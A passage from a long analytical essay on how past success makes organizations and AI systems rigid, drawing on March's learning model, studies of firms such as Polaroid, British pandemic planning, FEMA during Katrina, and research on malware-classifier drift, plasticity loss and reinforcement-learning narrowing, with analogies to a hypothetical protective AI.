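For example, if p₂ is 0.5 and seven out of ten better-informed people disagree with the code on some point, k is 4 and the code has a 94 per cent chance of changing.

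Nobody in the model observes reality directly. Reality affects the organization only by determining who counts as better informed, much as a company might know which branches do well without knowing why. The code can learn false beliefs from well-informed people, and other people can then learn them from the code.

March ran the model 80 times for each combination of settings. The beliefs in the code and those of the people always grew more alike until they were identical. After that nothing changed, even though some of the beliefs were false.

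The organization ended up knowing more when its people adopted the code slowly. Suppose one person is right about something and the code is wrong. If p₁, her chance of adopting the code's view in each period, is 0.9, the chance that she still holds her own view after five periods is 1 in 100,000. If p₁ is 0.1, the chance is 59 per cent, so the organization has much longer to correct the code using her view. The results were by far the best when people learned slowly from the code and the organization quickly updated the code from what they knew.

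A mixture of fast learners (p₁ = 0.9) and slow learners (p₁ = 0.1) also did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. But the slow learners contributed most of the new knowledge, while the fast learners gained most of the benefit before the group reached agreement. Individuals therefore have no personal reason to learn slowly, even though the organization needs some slow learners.

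March then let reality change, giving each dimension a 2 per cent chance of flipping in every period. The code's knowledge rose at first, because people still disagreed and the code could learn from those who were right. As their beliefs converged, the code lost its source of corrections while reality kept changing, and its knowledge fell until it was no better than chance.

At this rate, fixed beliefs lose half their advantage over guessing about every 17 periods. If everyone agrees on a code that is correct on 27 of the 30 dimensions, it will be correct on about 21 of them on average after 17 periods and about 18 after 34, compared with 15 for guessing.

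When March gave each person a 10 per cent chance of being replaced in each period, the decline did not happen and the code kept a moderate level of knowledge. The recruits had random beliefs, so on average they knew less than the people they replaced. They helped because their beliefs differed from the code's, and some happened to be right where it was wrong. March warns that recruits chosen for their resemblance to the existing code would help much less. Turnover also harms the code when newcomers learn slowly, because people leave before the organization has used its existing knowledge.

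The model's results follow from its assumptions and are not evidence that real organizations behave this way. The most questionable assumption is that people never test their beliefs against the world, since a real engineer can learn from a crack in her bridge without a colleague telling her anything.

Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, relaxed this assumption using March's original program. He let people experiment by changing their beliefs at random, and found that this greatly improved the organization's learning in moderation, but that constant experimentation discarded beliefs that were already correct. Low rates of turnover were also useful. He recommends using recent performance instead of a long record to choose the people who shape the code, particularly when the environment is changing quickly.

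Rodan argues that an organization that experiments only on matters it has not yet settled will eventually stop experimenting, because it has fewer unsettled matters left as it learns. Nobody then checks its settled beliefs, even as changes in the world make them false. By inference, a protective AI that explored only where it was uncertain could miss a hazard that contradicted something it considered established.

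### What a good record leaves out

Levinthal and March trace these problems to how organizations make experience easier to learn from. Organizations simplify experience, for example by dividing work among departments that each watch their own results. They also specialize, concentrating on activities they already do well. Both practices improve performance on average but lead organizations to overlook distant times, distant places and failures.

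Skills that pay off now crowd out skills that may be needed later, which does harm in the long run. Ford became extremely efficient at building the Model T and drove its cost down, but when it finally moved to the Model A, it had to shut its factory for a considerable period. Levinthal and March take this example from William Abernathy and Kenneth Wayne (1974).

A firm powerful enough to set its industry's standards faces an additional danger, because it gets plenty of practice at imposing its own plans and very little at adjusting to anyone else's. If a change it cannot control comes along, it may not have time to learn how to respond. A guardian that had spent decades suppressing dangerous technologies might be in the same position when it met a natural process it could not suppress, although this is again an inference from firms.

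Organizations try to prepare by building up knowledge before they need it. This works well if only a few situations are possible. Otherwise they have to decide what to learn without knowing what they will face, and by the time they find out, it may be too late to learn. Narrow knowledge is easier to justify than broad knowledge because its uses are obvious and its benefits come early, but broad knowledge makes an organization better at judging and absorbing unfamiliar ideas.

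People see the nearby effects of their actions more clearly than the distant ones, so distant places suffer. What suits a department may not suit the company, and what suits the company may not suit the economy. Similarly, solving an immediate problem at one level of an organization can hide a larger problem at another. If a weapons manufacturer's sales staff respond to cuts in the American defence budget by finding customers abroad, its directors feel less pressure to ask whether the company should still be making weapons.

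Successful organizations have fewer failures to observe. People who settle into work they are good at see mostly successes and become more confident than their experience justifies. Companies then promote the successful people, some of whom were partly lucky, so their leaders have seen even less failure than everyone else.

The problem is worst for rare disasters. Levinthal and March expect most people who work in nuclear safety to overestimate how safe they have made things, because they hardly ever experience a major accident. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 1 in 100 per year at one plant and 1 in 1,000 at another. The more dangerous plant has a 67 per cent chance of going forty years without a disaster, compared with 96 per cent for the safer one. If an inspector does not know which plant she is looking at, a clean forty-year record should raise her odds that it is the safer one by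 a factor of only about 1.4.

The same calculation applies to any protector with a long record, including a guardian. Forty years without a catastrophe could show that the guardian handles known hazards well, if it met many of them, but would show much less about how it would handle a type of hazard that had never appeared.

An organization that always succeeds can also credit the wrong methods, which Levitt and March call superstitious learning. Its members associate success with whatever they happen to be doing and become committed to routines that may have contributed nothing. After twenty dry years, a flood agency that inspects its embankments every Monday may come to believe that the inspections prevented floods.

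### Evidence from banks and computer makers

Barnett and Hansen looked for the benefits and costs of experience among retail banks in Illinois. They started from the idea that competition makes organizations learn. A bank that faces a rival looks for improvements, and if it finds them, the rival has to improve as well. Evolutionary biologists call this race the Red Queen, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. A bank that has been through years of this competition should therefore be better at surviving.

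Barnett and Hansen estimated how a bank's rate of failure depended on the competition it had lived through. Recent competition was associated with a lower rate of failure, and competition in the more distant past with a higher one. They interpret the harm from old experience as a competency trap, in which banks had adapted to conditions that no longer held. They also predicted harm for banks that had faced many different generations of rivals, because each generation may call for a different response, and their results supported this.

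A later study of American computer makers shows in detail how such an analysis works. Barnett and Pontikes (2008), in *The Red Queen, Success Bias, and Organizational Inertia*, used records of 2,602 manufacturers and modelled a firm's rate of failure as

failure rate = baseline × exp(aK + b_D·T_D + b_R·T_R)

K is the number of different rivals the firm has ever faced. T_D and T_R measure its distant and recent experience in rival-years, where one rival-year means facing one rival for one year. Barnett and Pontikes divide the number of rivals in each past year by the square root of how many years ago that was. The sum is recent experience, and the rest of the total is distant experience. A firm that has faced ten rivals in each of the past four years has 40 rival-years in all, of which about 28 count as recent and 12 as distant.

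b_R should be negative if experience helps, and b_D should be positive if there is a competency trap. If b_D were 0.02, an invented value, the 12 distant rival-years would raise the firm's failure rate by about 27 per cent.

Firms with a lot of recent experience usually have a lot of distant experience as well. The correlation between the two measures was about 0.9 among the computer makers, so few firms had much of one and little of the other. A statistical model can then easily overestimate the harm from one and the benefit from the other. The Illinois study also divided each bank's history into recent and distant parts, so similar caution applies to its results.

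Selection makes the benefit of recent experience harder to interpret. Weak banks tend to fail early, so banks with long experience are stronger than average, and experience could look protective even if no bank had learned anything. Selection would tend to hide any harm from distant experience, so finding that harm is more informative. But the harm could have other explanations. For example, a bank that faced plenty of competition in the past but little recently may be in a once-prosperous town that is now shrinking, and some of the harm could come from the town's decline unless the analysis fully captures local conditions.

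Even if the harm is real, the results are consistent with a competency trap but do not show that these banks ignored a better method. They may have looked for one and found nothing, or found one and failed to put it into practice.

Barnett and Pontikes also tested whether success can push firms into new markets. They expected firms that had survived competition in the midrange computer market to be more likely to move into microcomputers, and more likely to fail there, because managers who had won for years would overestimate how well their firm could do something new. They report evidence for both predictions.

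On this account, success made firms too willing to try something new. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the competency trap, in which success keeps an organization using the same methods. Levinthal and March suggest a possible explanation, citing research which found that decision-makers slightly above their target take few risks, while those far above it take more. An organization with modest success might therefore keep its methods, while one with great success rushes to try unfamiliar ones.

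A guardian with forty years of unbroken success might keep fighting the phosphate crystal with quarantine, or it might treat the world's farmland with an additive it had barely tested. Either way, its mistake would be to trust its record on hazards that the record does not cover.

### Polaroid and the digital camera

Polaroid, the American company that made instant photography popular, is a well-known example of a successful firm losing its market to a new technology. Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti published a detailed study of the company in 2000, based partly on interviews with former employees.

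Polaroid began working on electronic imaging in the early 1980s, invested heavily in it, and had a prototype high-resolution digital camera by 1992. But it did not start selling one until 1996, when many other companies already had digital cameras on the market.

Tripsas and Gavetti trace the delay to senior managers' beliefs about how the business made money. Polaroid had sold cameras cheaply and earned its profits from film, as razor companies do with blades. Digital cameras used no film. Managers had supported the research, but they were reluctant to back a product whose profit had to come from the camera itself. They kept looking for digital products that would let them sell something like film.

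Polaroid explored the new technology and became good at it, so a simple competency trap does not describe its case well. Its past success held it back by shaping the beliefs that managers used to decide which products to fund. In terms of the three failures described earlier, the company recognized the change and learned how to respond, but did not change course in time. More research would not have fixed this. This suggests that a guardian could run excellent experiments and still reject the results, if it judged them by standards it formed while fighting older hazards.

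One objection to using Polaroid as an example is that people study it because it failed. Suppose that when a new technology arrives, 100 established firms stay with their old business, 100 switch to the new technology, and 40 in each group go bankrupt. A writer looking for examples of rigidity would find 40 bankrupt firms that had refused to change, each with a persuasive story, even though refusing made no difference to the bankruptcy rate. The 60 firms that refused and survived would attract little attention, as would the 40 that switched and went bankrupt. Levinthal and March describe a similar bias in the stories companies tell about successful exploration, which leave out the many paths that could have led to failure.

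Hindsight adds to the problem. In 1992 nobody could be sure how soon ordinary people would buy digital cameras, or whether they would stop wanting prints. Managers who protected a profitable film business then may have made a reasonable bet that turned out badly.

Polaroid had already fallen behind in digital cameras when Tripsas and Gavetti studied it, so they may have chosen it partly for that reason, although they finished before it filed for bankruptcy in 2001. The case is better evidence of how past success can shape managers' decisions than of how often it ruins companies. Estimating that would require a sample of firms chosen before anyone knew which would fail. The studies of banks and computer makers come closer because they include survivors as well as failures, but their records contain nothing about what the managers believed.

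## What happened when protective agencies met hazards they had not prepared for?

Public agencies that guard against disasters resemble a protective AI more closely than firms do. They have no competitors to replace them, and in most years the disaster doesn't come, so they learn little about whether they are ready. Official inquiries have examined two that failed badly. British planners had prepared for pandemic influenza but faced a coronavirus. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had recently joined a department focused on terrorism when Hurricane Katrina struck.

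Critics have said that both agencies prepared for the wrong thing. Either one is a case of the competency trap, in which practice with one method keeps an organization from taking up a better one, only if skill or investment in the known hazard displaced preparation for others. An agency with inattentive leaders or no money would also have failed.

### British planning for influenza

Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19, concluded in *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic and that its only national strategy, which dated from 2011, was out of date and hard to adapt. Before 2020, many people in Britain and abroad had believed that the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic.

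The strategy dealt with influenza. Planners assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 per cent of the sick would die if no treatment worked. In the UK's 2020 population of 67 million, that means up to 837,500 deaths. Planners also assumed that a new virus would almost certainly spread whatever anyone did, so they focused on coping with the effects. They expected to manage between 210,000 and 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, while healthy people carried on with their lives as far as possible. They did not discuss suppression, which means reducing transmission enough to make the epidemic shrink.

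Officials considered other new diseases, but only in small outbreaks. In the 2019 risk assessment, their reasonable worst case was 32.8 million people ill and 820,000 dead for influenza, but 2,000 ill and 200 dead for any other emerging infection. They based the second scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that infected about 8,000 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. The expert committee that advised on it had called such an outbreak likely, but said it could not yet estimate anything beyond that.

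The methods and equipment were based on these two scenarios. Health officials would respond to a rare and deadly infection by testing patients, tracing their contacts and isolating them. England had four treatment centres for such airborne diseases, with eight beds in total. Nobody had arranged to test, trace and isolate people on the scale of a pandemic. Public Health England, the agency responsible for testing, used "large scale" to mean a few hundred cases.

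An outbreak can pass through that range quickly. In 2016 officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in an exercise called Alice, which ended with 50 confirmed cases. If cases double every four days, 50 cases become 2,000 in about three weeks and a million in about eight.

Responding to Covid-19 before there was a vaccine required mass testing and contact tracing, quarantine and border controls. Britain had to build its testing and tracing systems almost from scratch. Ministers virtually abandoned the 2011 strategy and turned to lockdown, which they had never planned. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry that there were no guidelines for when to impose a lockdown or what it should achieve.

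This looks most like an inability to respond, one of the three failures that "rigid" can cover. Officials recognized that they faced a new disease and dropped their plan when it didn't fit, but they had no practised response of the right size to replace it. They were also slow, and *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2025) reports the inquiry's later finding that the failure to act sooner could have led to more than 20,000 deaths. Part of the fault lay in the rules for choosing among routines, which is where Hannan and Freeman would look for it. British health workers knew how to trace contacts and isolate cases, but their superiors had reserved those methods for small outbreaks.

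### Did influenza crowd out everything else?

In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic. Its organizers concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. A competency trap would not explain this result, because planners trapped by their focus on influenza should at least have been good at handling it. By June 2020, officials had still not finished acting on 14 of the exercise's 22 lessons. The board that oversaw this work did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

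Masks, gowns and gloves would have been useful against either influenza or Covid-19, and some hospitals and care homes ran short of them. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 1 Public Hearing on 19 July 2023* (2023), the doctors' union argues that the stockpile had long been deficient although people knew the risk to health workers. The union represents those workers, so it is not neutral, but participants in several exercises had raised the same problem. A severe influenza pandemic in 2020 might therefore have gone badly too, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Britain had become too good at fighting influenza.

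The government did move money and staff between tasks, but influenza planning was among the tasks that lost them. In 2018 and 2019 it transferred officials to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Two former ministers told the inquiry that these preparations had helped in the end, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy when the pandemic came. Hallett replies that the influenza work was already so late that it would have missed its deadline even without Yellowhammer.

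She gives no example of officials spending money on influenza that they would otherwise have spent on coronaviruses. The closest example comes from Katharine Hammond, who ran the office that produced the national risk assessments. She said the office lacked the capacity to plan for several pandemic scenarios. If officials could plan for only one, choosing influenza did exclude the rest, but the shortage of staff forced the choice.

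There is better evidence that influenza drew attention away from other diseases. Officials described the strategy as "ready for flu, ready for anything", and Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer for most of the decade, could not recall any debate about including other diseases. The 2009 influenza pandemic had turned out mild, and an official reviewer called the response proportionate and effective, though she warned that a more severe virus would probably have overwhelmed public health staff. Hallett thinks the episode gave governments a false sense of security. During Cygnus, participants relied on their memories of 2009 instead of consulting the plans.

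People believed the influenza plan would work, even though practice had not made it especially effective, and that belief gave them a reason not to look for anything else. This resembles the earlier account in which organizations stop searching once their results meet a target.

Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that planning for the wrong virus was a less serious mistake than the doctrine that nobody could stop a pandemic from spreading. He had been responsible for the strategy for 18 months when Covid-19 arrived, so he had a motive to blame a doctrine he had inherited, but he may be right. Influenza passes between people within a few days, which leaves little time to trace contacts, so the doctrine made more sense for influenza than for SARS. If planners applied it to other diseases because they knew influenza best, their expertise misled them.

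Neglect explains more of the record. After SARS, the virologist Philip Mortimer urged Britain to maintain laboratories, contact tracers and isolation beds, and warned against quick fixes each time a new threat appeared. In 2005 the Health Protection Agency reported that countries with large SARS outbreaks had controlled them by tracing and quarantine, without a vaccine or a rapid test. Exercise Alice produced 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing for MERS and a paper on South Korea's experience. The health department assigned none of them to anyone. It also paused its research on quarantine in East Asia. From 2008 to 2019, officials repeatedly stated in the risk assessments that they had a national plan for SARS, but the government could not produce one when Hallett asked for it.

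A competency trap starts from a comparison of results, which these officials never made. They agreed that testing and tracing mattered and wrote that down, but they did not carry out the work.

The UK Government (2025) accepted in its response that the country had not been as prepared as it should have been. NHS Providers' *Summary of Covid-19 Inquiry statement by the Chancellor* (2025) reports that the minister Pat McFadden pointed to years of under-investment in public services. This explanation was convenient for him because his party had been in opposition for most of those years. The government agreed with most of Hallett's recommendations, but *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025) reports that it did not adopt the one she considered most important, an independent body to oversee preparation for national emergencies.

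### FEMA and Hurricane Katrina

FEMA coordinates federal help after disasters in the United States. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress moved FEMA's staff, money and powers into the new Department of Homeland Security. Congress did this mainly because of terrorism, but it also meant to improve the response to natural disasters. The government rewrote its emergency plans and spent billions of dollars. From 2003, emergency managers complained that the department was stripping FEMA of authority and resources, partly because of its focus on terrorism.

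Hurricane Katrina came ashore on 29 August 2005. It devastated an area about as large as the United Kingdom and killed more than 1,500 people, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006). Tens of thousands of people went without essentials for almost a week.

FEMA had dealt with hurricanes before Katrina. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs pointed out that forecasters had predicted where and when the storm would strike. A year earlier, in an exercise called Hurricane Pam, officials had rehearsed their response to a hurricane that flooded New Orleans. Responders did not have to discover anything new to provide the boats, buses, water, radios and direction that people in the disaster area needed.

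The response failed in delivery. Richard Skinner, the department's Inspector General, found that communications were poor, agencies lacked coordination, and supplies did not reach the right places in time. His findings supported many of those in *A Failure of Initiative*, which a House select committee had published two months earlier. According to the Jackson Free Press, the Senate's investigation also concluded that the department had either misunderstood the federal disaster plans or refused to follow them.

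Skinner gave the most direct evidence of displacement in either case. He concluded that the focus on terrorism had left the department unable to deal with the hurricane's aftermath, as WUNC reported in *report slams homeland response to katrina* (2006). The department, FEMA's parent, had turned to a newer danger and let an old skill decline. FEMA had decades of practice with hurricanes, so a competency trap would instead have kept it working on them while it neglected terrorism.

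It is also doubtful that the department had become good at responding to terrorist attacks. After a chemical attack on Chicago, rescuers would need working radios, clear command and prompt supplies, just as they did in New Orleans. The Senate committee wondered how much worse the response would have been to a disaster that came without warning, and gave such an attack as an example. The department may have spent its money on preventing attacks and very little on dealing with their consequences, in which case prevention did displace response. If it had spent heavily on response and still performed this badly, the money was wasted.

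The Senate's investigators put more weight on leadership and money. They said years of poor leadership and inadequate funding had crippled FEMA, and they recommended abolishing it and starting again, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Senate Panel Advises Scrapping, Then Rebuilding, FEMA* (2006). They also found that officials at every level of government had neglected to prepare for a disaster they had been warned about, as American City & County reported in *Senate Homeland Security Committee*. New Orleans had neglected such preparations for years, which a change of priorities in Washington does little to explain.

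Michael Brown, FEMA's director, said he had told the White House several times that his agency lacked the money and staff for a catastrophe. Senators recorded his account in the additional views published with *Hurricane Katrina*. He had every reason to shift the blame after the disaster, but his complaint that the department was not giving FEMA what it needed also shows why underfunding and displacement are hard to separate. If the department had spent that money on terrorism, underfunding was how the displacement happened, but if nobody had spent it, FEMA was just short of money. Only budgets showing where the money went, as well as how much FEMA received, could settle this.

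Hannan and Freeman's warning about the dangers of core change suggests instead that the reorganization itself did the harm, even though it was meant to prepare the country for a new danger. Katrina arrived about two and a half years after FEMA joined the department, and confusion over plans and coordination is what their theory would predict.

Some observers doubt that FEMA had declined much. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that many complaints about its performance as part of the department were unfounded, but accepted that the country was not ready for a catastrophe. FEMA may have been competent enough for an ordinary hurricane but overwhelmed by the size of this one.

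### South Korea after MERS

South Korea fared better. In May 2015 a traveller brought MERS home from the Middle East, and the disease spread through healthcare facilities. The authorities quarantined about 17,000 people. Afterwards they created spare isolation beds, rooms with ventilators and dialysis, and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly.

In January 2020 they used this capacity to find people infected with Covid-19 and isolate them. Christopher Wormald, the senior official in Britain's health department, told the inquiry that the key difference was how large an outbreak each country could contain. Taiwan, which had been through SARS, also traced and quarantined people within days.

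One could object that South Korea was lucky that Covid-19, like MERS, is caused by a coronavirus. Hallett gives approximate figures for how similar the two diseases are.

| Disease | Share of cases that were fatal | Infection without symptoms widespread? | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2002–2003 | 9.6% | No | 8,096 cases |
| MERS, from 2012 | 34.3% | Not at first, but more reports over time | 2,519 cases |
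| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 2.5–10% | Yes | Most of the world's people |
| Influenza, 1968–1970 | 0.1–0.2% | Yes | Most of the world's people |
| Covid-19 | 0.67–1.18% (of all infections) | Yes | Most of the world's people |

By these measures, Covid-19 was closer to pandemic influenza than to MERS. It killed a small share of those it infected, many people carried it without knowing, and it spread almost everywhere. If how similar the hazards were overall decided the outcome, British planners should have had the advantage.

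South Korea benefited because the same methods worked. Without a vaccine or a cure, doctors can still test people, trace their contacts and isolate the infected. Laboratories can switch to a new virus once someone has designed a test for it, and isolation beds are useful against many infections. Planners who expected to rely on influenza antivirals and vaccines had less they could reuse.

Both diseases were caused by viruses that spread from person to person through the air, and South Korea had invested in methods for dealing with such viruses. Contact tracers could do nothing about the phosphate crystal described earlier, and laboratories equipped to find viruses would need different instruments to study it. The case therefore supports the idea that experience carries over to a new hazard when the remedies overlap, but it gives little reason to expect help when they don't. Preparing for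 hazards of any kind would require going further than South Korea did.

South Korea had also learned from a failure. Its MERS outbreak was bad enough to show the authorities what they lacked, but small enough for the country to recover and make changes. Britain's recent experience was mostly reassuring, with one confirmed case of SARS, no deaths from it, and then a mild influenza pandemic. Levinthal and March would expect such results to make people overconfident.

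A protective AI might also learn more from a contained failure than from another success, though the evidence here comes from only two countries. British officials had already seen many of the same weaknesses in their exercises but had not acted on them. A government may need a real outbreak to persuade it to pay for spare hospital beds. If so, South Korea's advantage was political will and money as much as knowledge.

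### How far a few chosen cases can go

Britain and FEMA, like Polaroid, attracted investigators because they had failed, so these cases cannot show how often narrow preparation ends in failure. The choice of South Korea has the opposite bias, because British investigators became interested in it after it had done well. A fairer study would compare how well Covid-19 was handled in every place that had a serious outbreak of SARS or MERS, such as Canada and Saudi Arabia, and in similar countries without that experience.

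The planners' choices also look worse in hindsight than they were. Experts across the Western world ranked influenza as the greatest pandemic risk, and Hallett agrees that it still is. Two of her expert witnesses said nobody could reasonably expect Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale. But one of them, Jimmy Whitworth, also described a coronavirus pandemic as a "reasonable bet" before 2020. Putting influenza first was sensible, but Hallett criticizes officials for doing so to the effective exclusion of everything else.

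Each failure had several plausible causes. Hallett blames the British inaction on competing priorities, bureaucracy, officials who left and took their knowledge with them, and a lack of openness. Nobody can tell from a single outcome how much each cause contributed, or whether removing one would have been enough to prevent the failure. To isolate the effect of specialization, researchers would need to compare agencies that had similar budgets and leadership but differed in how much they concentrated on one hazard. They would also have to measure readiness before the disaster, which is difficult. An international index of health security, for example, rated Britain highly in 2019.

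Both failures involved hazards that were at least partly familiar. British officials had rehearsed a MERS outbreak, and FEMA had dealt with hurricanes for decades. The two cases still show that a protective agency can fail against a danger it has already studied, and can go more than fifteen years without acting on a correct warning.

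## Do AI systems trained on known problems lose the ability to handle new ones?

The officials who failed in Britain and at FEMA had budgets, careers and political superiors to think about. A trained AI system may have none of these. But machine learning researchers have studied three effects that could still leave it badly prepared for a new problem:

- Distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the data it meets in use. The system keeps its skill, but the skill no longer fits the situation.
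- Loss of plasticity is a decline in a neural network's ability to learn new tasks after long training on earlier ones.
- Narrowing happens when training concentrates a model on solutions that have earned rewards, so that it seldom tries others.

Loss of plasticity and narrowing would be more serious than distribution shift, because with either of the first two, further training can make a system worse at something it could do before.

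### Malware detectors and new malware

A malware classifier learns to separate malicious apps from harmless ones by comparing labelled examples of both. If most of the malicious apps in its training data send text messages to expensive numbers, it will learn to flag apps that ask for permission to send texts. If criminals then switch to apps that lock people's photos and demand a ransom, the classifier will pass them as harmless, because nothing in its training linked photos to crime. The guardian makes a similar mistake when it fails to recognize the phosphate crystal and files the reports under drought.

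Laboratory tests can hide this weakness. Some published Android malware classifiers scored up to 0.99 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that two common mistakes had inflated such scores.

One mistake was to ignore dates. Researchers who split a collection of apps at random may train a classifier on malware from June and test it on malware from January. A classifier in real use has no access to future malware, and the test doesn't measure how well it detects a type of malware that appeared after its training.

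The other mistake was to use unrealistic proportions of malware. Suppose a classifier catches 95 per cent of malicious apps and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of harmless ones. In a test with 500 of each, it catches 475, misses 25 and raises 25 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.95. If only 100 of the 1,000 apps are malicious, the same classifier catches 95, misses 5 and raises 45 false alarms, and its F1 falls to 0.79.

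Pendlebury and colleagues set rules to prevent both mistakes and applied them to three published classifiers, using 129,000 apps spanning three years. This let them measure how performance decays over time and how well different remedies slow the decay.

A protective AI may score well on hazards drawn at random from the same collection as its training hazards, even if it could not handle any that appeared later. It would be fairer to train the AI only on hazards known before a certain year and test it on those discovered afterwards.

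One remedy for decay is to retrain the classifier on newer apps. Experts can't label all of them, so they may use active learning, in which people label only the apps the classifier is least certain about. This helps with those uncertain cases, but it can miss new malware that the classifier labels harmless with high confidence. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study, reports that classifiers may not perform consistently over time even with retraining.

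Retraining also has to wait until someone has identified examples of the new threat. A new type of malware may infect thousands of phones, each providing another example, but a protective AI might get only one example of a new kind of catastrophe. However, malware may be an unusually hard case because criminals redesign it to escape detection, which doesn't happen with natural hazards such as minerals.

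An old classifier misses new malware because its training data contained none. A new classifier trained on the same data would miss it too, so the decay does not show that practice harmed these classifiers.

### Networks that stop learning

Retraining can help only a system that can still learn. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that standard neural networks can lose much of this ability. A neural network consists of many simple units and learns by adjusting its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between those units.

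The researchers paired 1,000 categories of photographs to make a long sequence of tasks. A network might learn to tell cats from houses, then stop signs from school buses. For each task, it went through 1,200 training images 250 times and then sorted 200 images it had not seen. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well.

On early tasks, the networks sorted up to 88 per cent of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy had fallen to near or below that of a linear network, a far simpler system that can only add up weighted pixel values. The settings affected when the decline began, but it was severe across a wide range of them.

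In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network to sort images into 5 categories, then 10, and so on up to 100, while still training it on the old ones. At each stage, they also trained a fresh network on the same images. The experienced network did better at first, but after 40 categories it started to lose its ability to learn, and at 100 categories its accuracy was 5 per cent below that of the fresh network.

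The experienced network did worse than a similar one with less practice, which is the kind of harm that would make a protective AI's past success dangerous. But the harm took a long time to appear, and until then experience helped.

The decline can happen even if the task stays the same. Dohare and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, to teach a simulated robot to walk on a surface with constant friction. The robot improved for about 3 million training steps and then got much worse. After 20 million training steps, it failed at every attempt.

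Many units in these networks had become dormant, meaning they hardly responded to any input. Training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the network's errors. A dormant unit's weights have almost no effect, so training barely changes them and the unit tends to stay dormant. The units also became more alike, and in many cases the weights grew large. A new network's random weights give it a wide variety of units to build on, and long training gradually removes this variety.

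Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, puts some of the variety back. It adds four steps to ordinary training:

1. Score each unit by how strongly it responds and how large its outgoing weights are.
2. At regular intervals, pick the unit with the lowest score.
3. Give that unit new random incoming weights, and set its outgoing weights to zero so that it does not disturb what the network has already learned.
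4. Protect the new unit from replacement until it has had time to become useful.

In the experiment with 100 categories, the method replaced only about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 training steps, which was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. Simpler methods that keep the weights small also reduced the loss in many cases, so the loss is not inevitable in neural networks.

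The remedy resembles staff turnover in March's model, and the period of protection gives new units the practice that Levinthal and March say new ideas need. Organizations and networks may become rigid for different reasons, but in both systems, steadily adding a little random variety preserved the ability to learn.

Dohare and colleagues used fairly small networks. The large language models behind chatbots have many more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, which are still small by current standards.

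The researchers trained each model on 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian. They repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was never used to train the original, and measured how quickly the copy's errors fell.

Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese, but the effect was fairly small and began later in larger models. The two smallest began to decline right after the first cycle, and the model with 83 million parameters only after the seventh. Before the decline, training in other languages had usually helped, and the largest model had improved by more than 1.5 per cent.

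Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula to these results:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks a model can complete before it starts to decline, and P is the number of parameters in the model, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. Doubling P multiplies T by about 1.8, so larger models decline later but still decline. The formula gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with 1 billion parameters, and about 9 trillion tokens for one with 7 billion.

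Both figures fit an earlier study by Springer and colleagues (2025). They found that models with a billion parameters became harder to adapt after more than 2 trillion tokens of training, but saw no consistent sign of this in models with 7 billion. Under the formula, a model with 100 billion parameters would start to become harder to adapt at about 81 trillion tokens. That model would be more than 300 times larger than any in the experiment, so the estimate could be badly wrong.

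The cause is less clear in language models than in Dohare and colleagues' networks. In the model with 12 million parameters, the share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle, but the model's ability to learn kept declining. A steady mixture of all eight languages also eventually produced a decline in each of the three models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained on it, so an unusual sequence of languages was not the cause either.

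Loss of plasticity matters only if a system keeps learning by changing its weights. Developers usually freeze a language model's weights before releasing it. According to Dohare and colleagues, developers with a lot of new data commonly discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together. A guardian built this way would not lose plasticity during its forty years of service, but its makers would have to pay to train a new one whenever it had something substantial to learn. A guardian that learned continuously could end up like the one that understands the phosphate crystal but gets no better at treating it.

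### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model tries?

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning. A model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Because the model learns directly from its successes, this training may crowd out alternatives in the way March described.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures how well the model usually does, and pass@k for a large k measures how many of the problems it can solve at all.

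Training can improve a model's performance on one problem and damage it on another. In an invented example, the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves problem A in 30 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent.

| Model | Success on A | Success on B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

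The trained model is nearly three times as good on a single attempt, but it has lost problem B completely.

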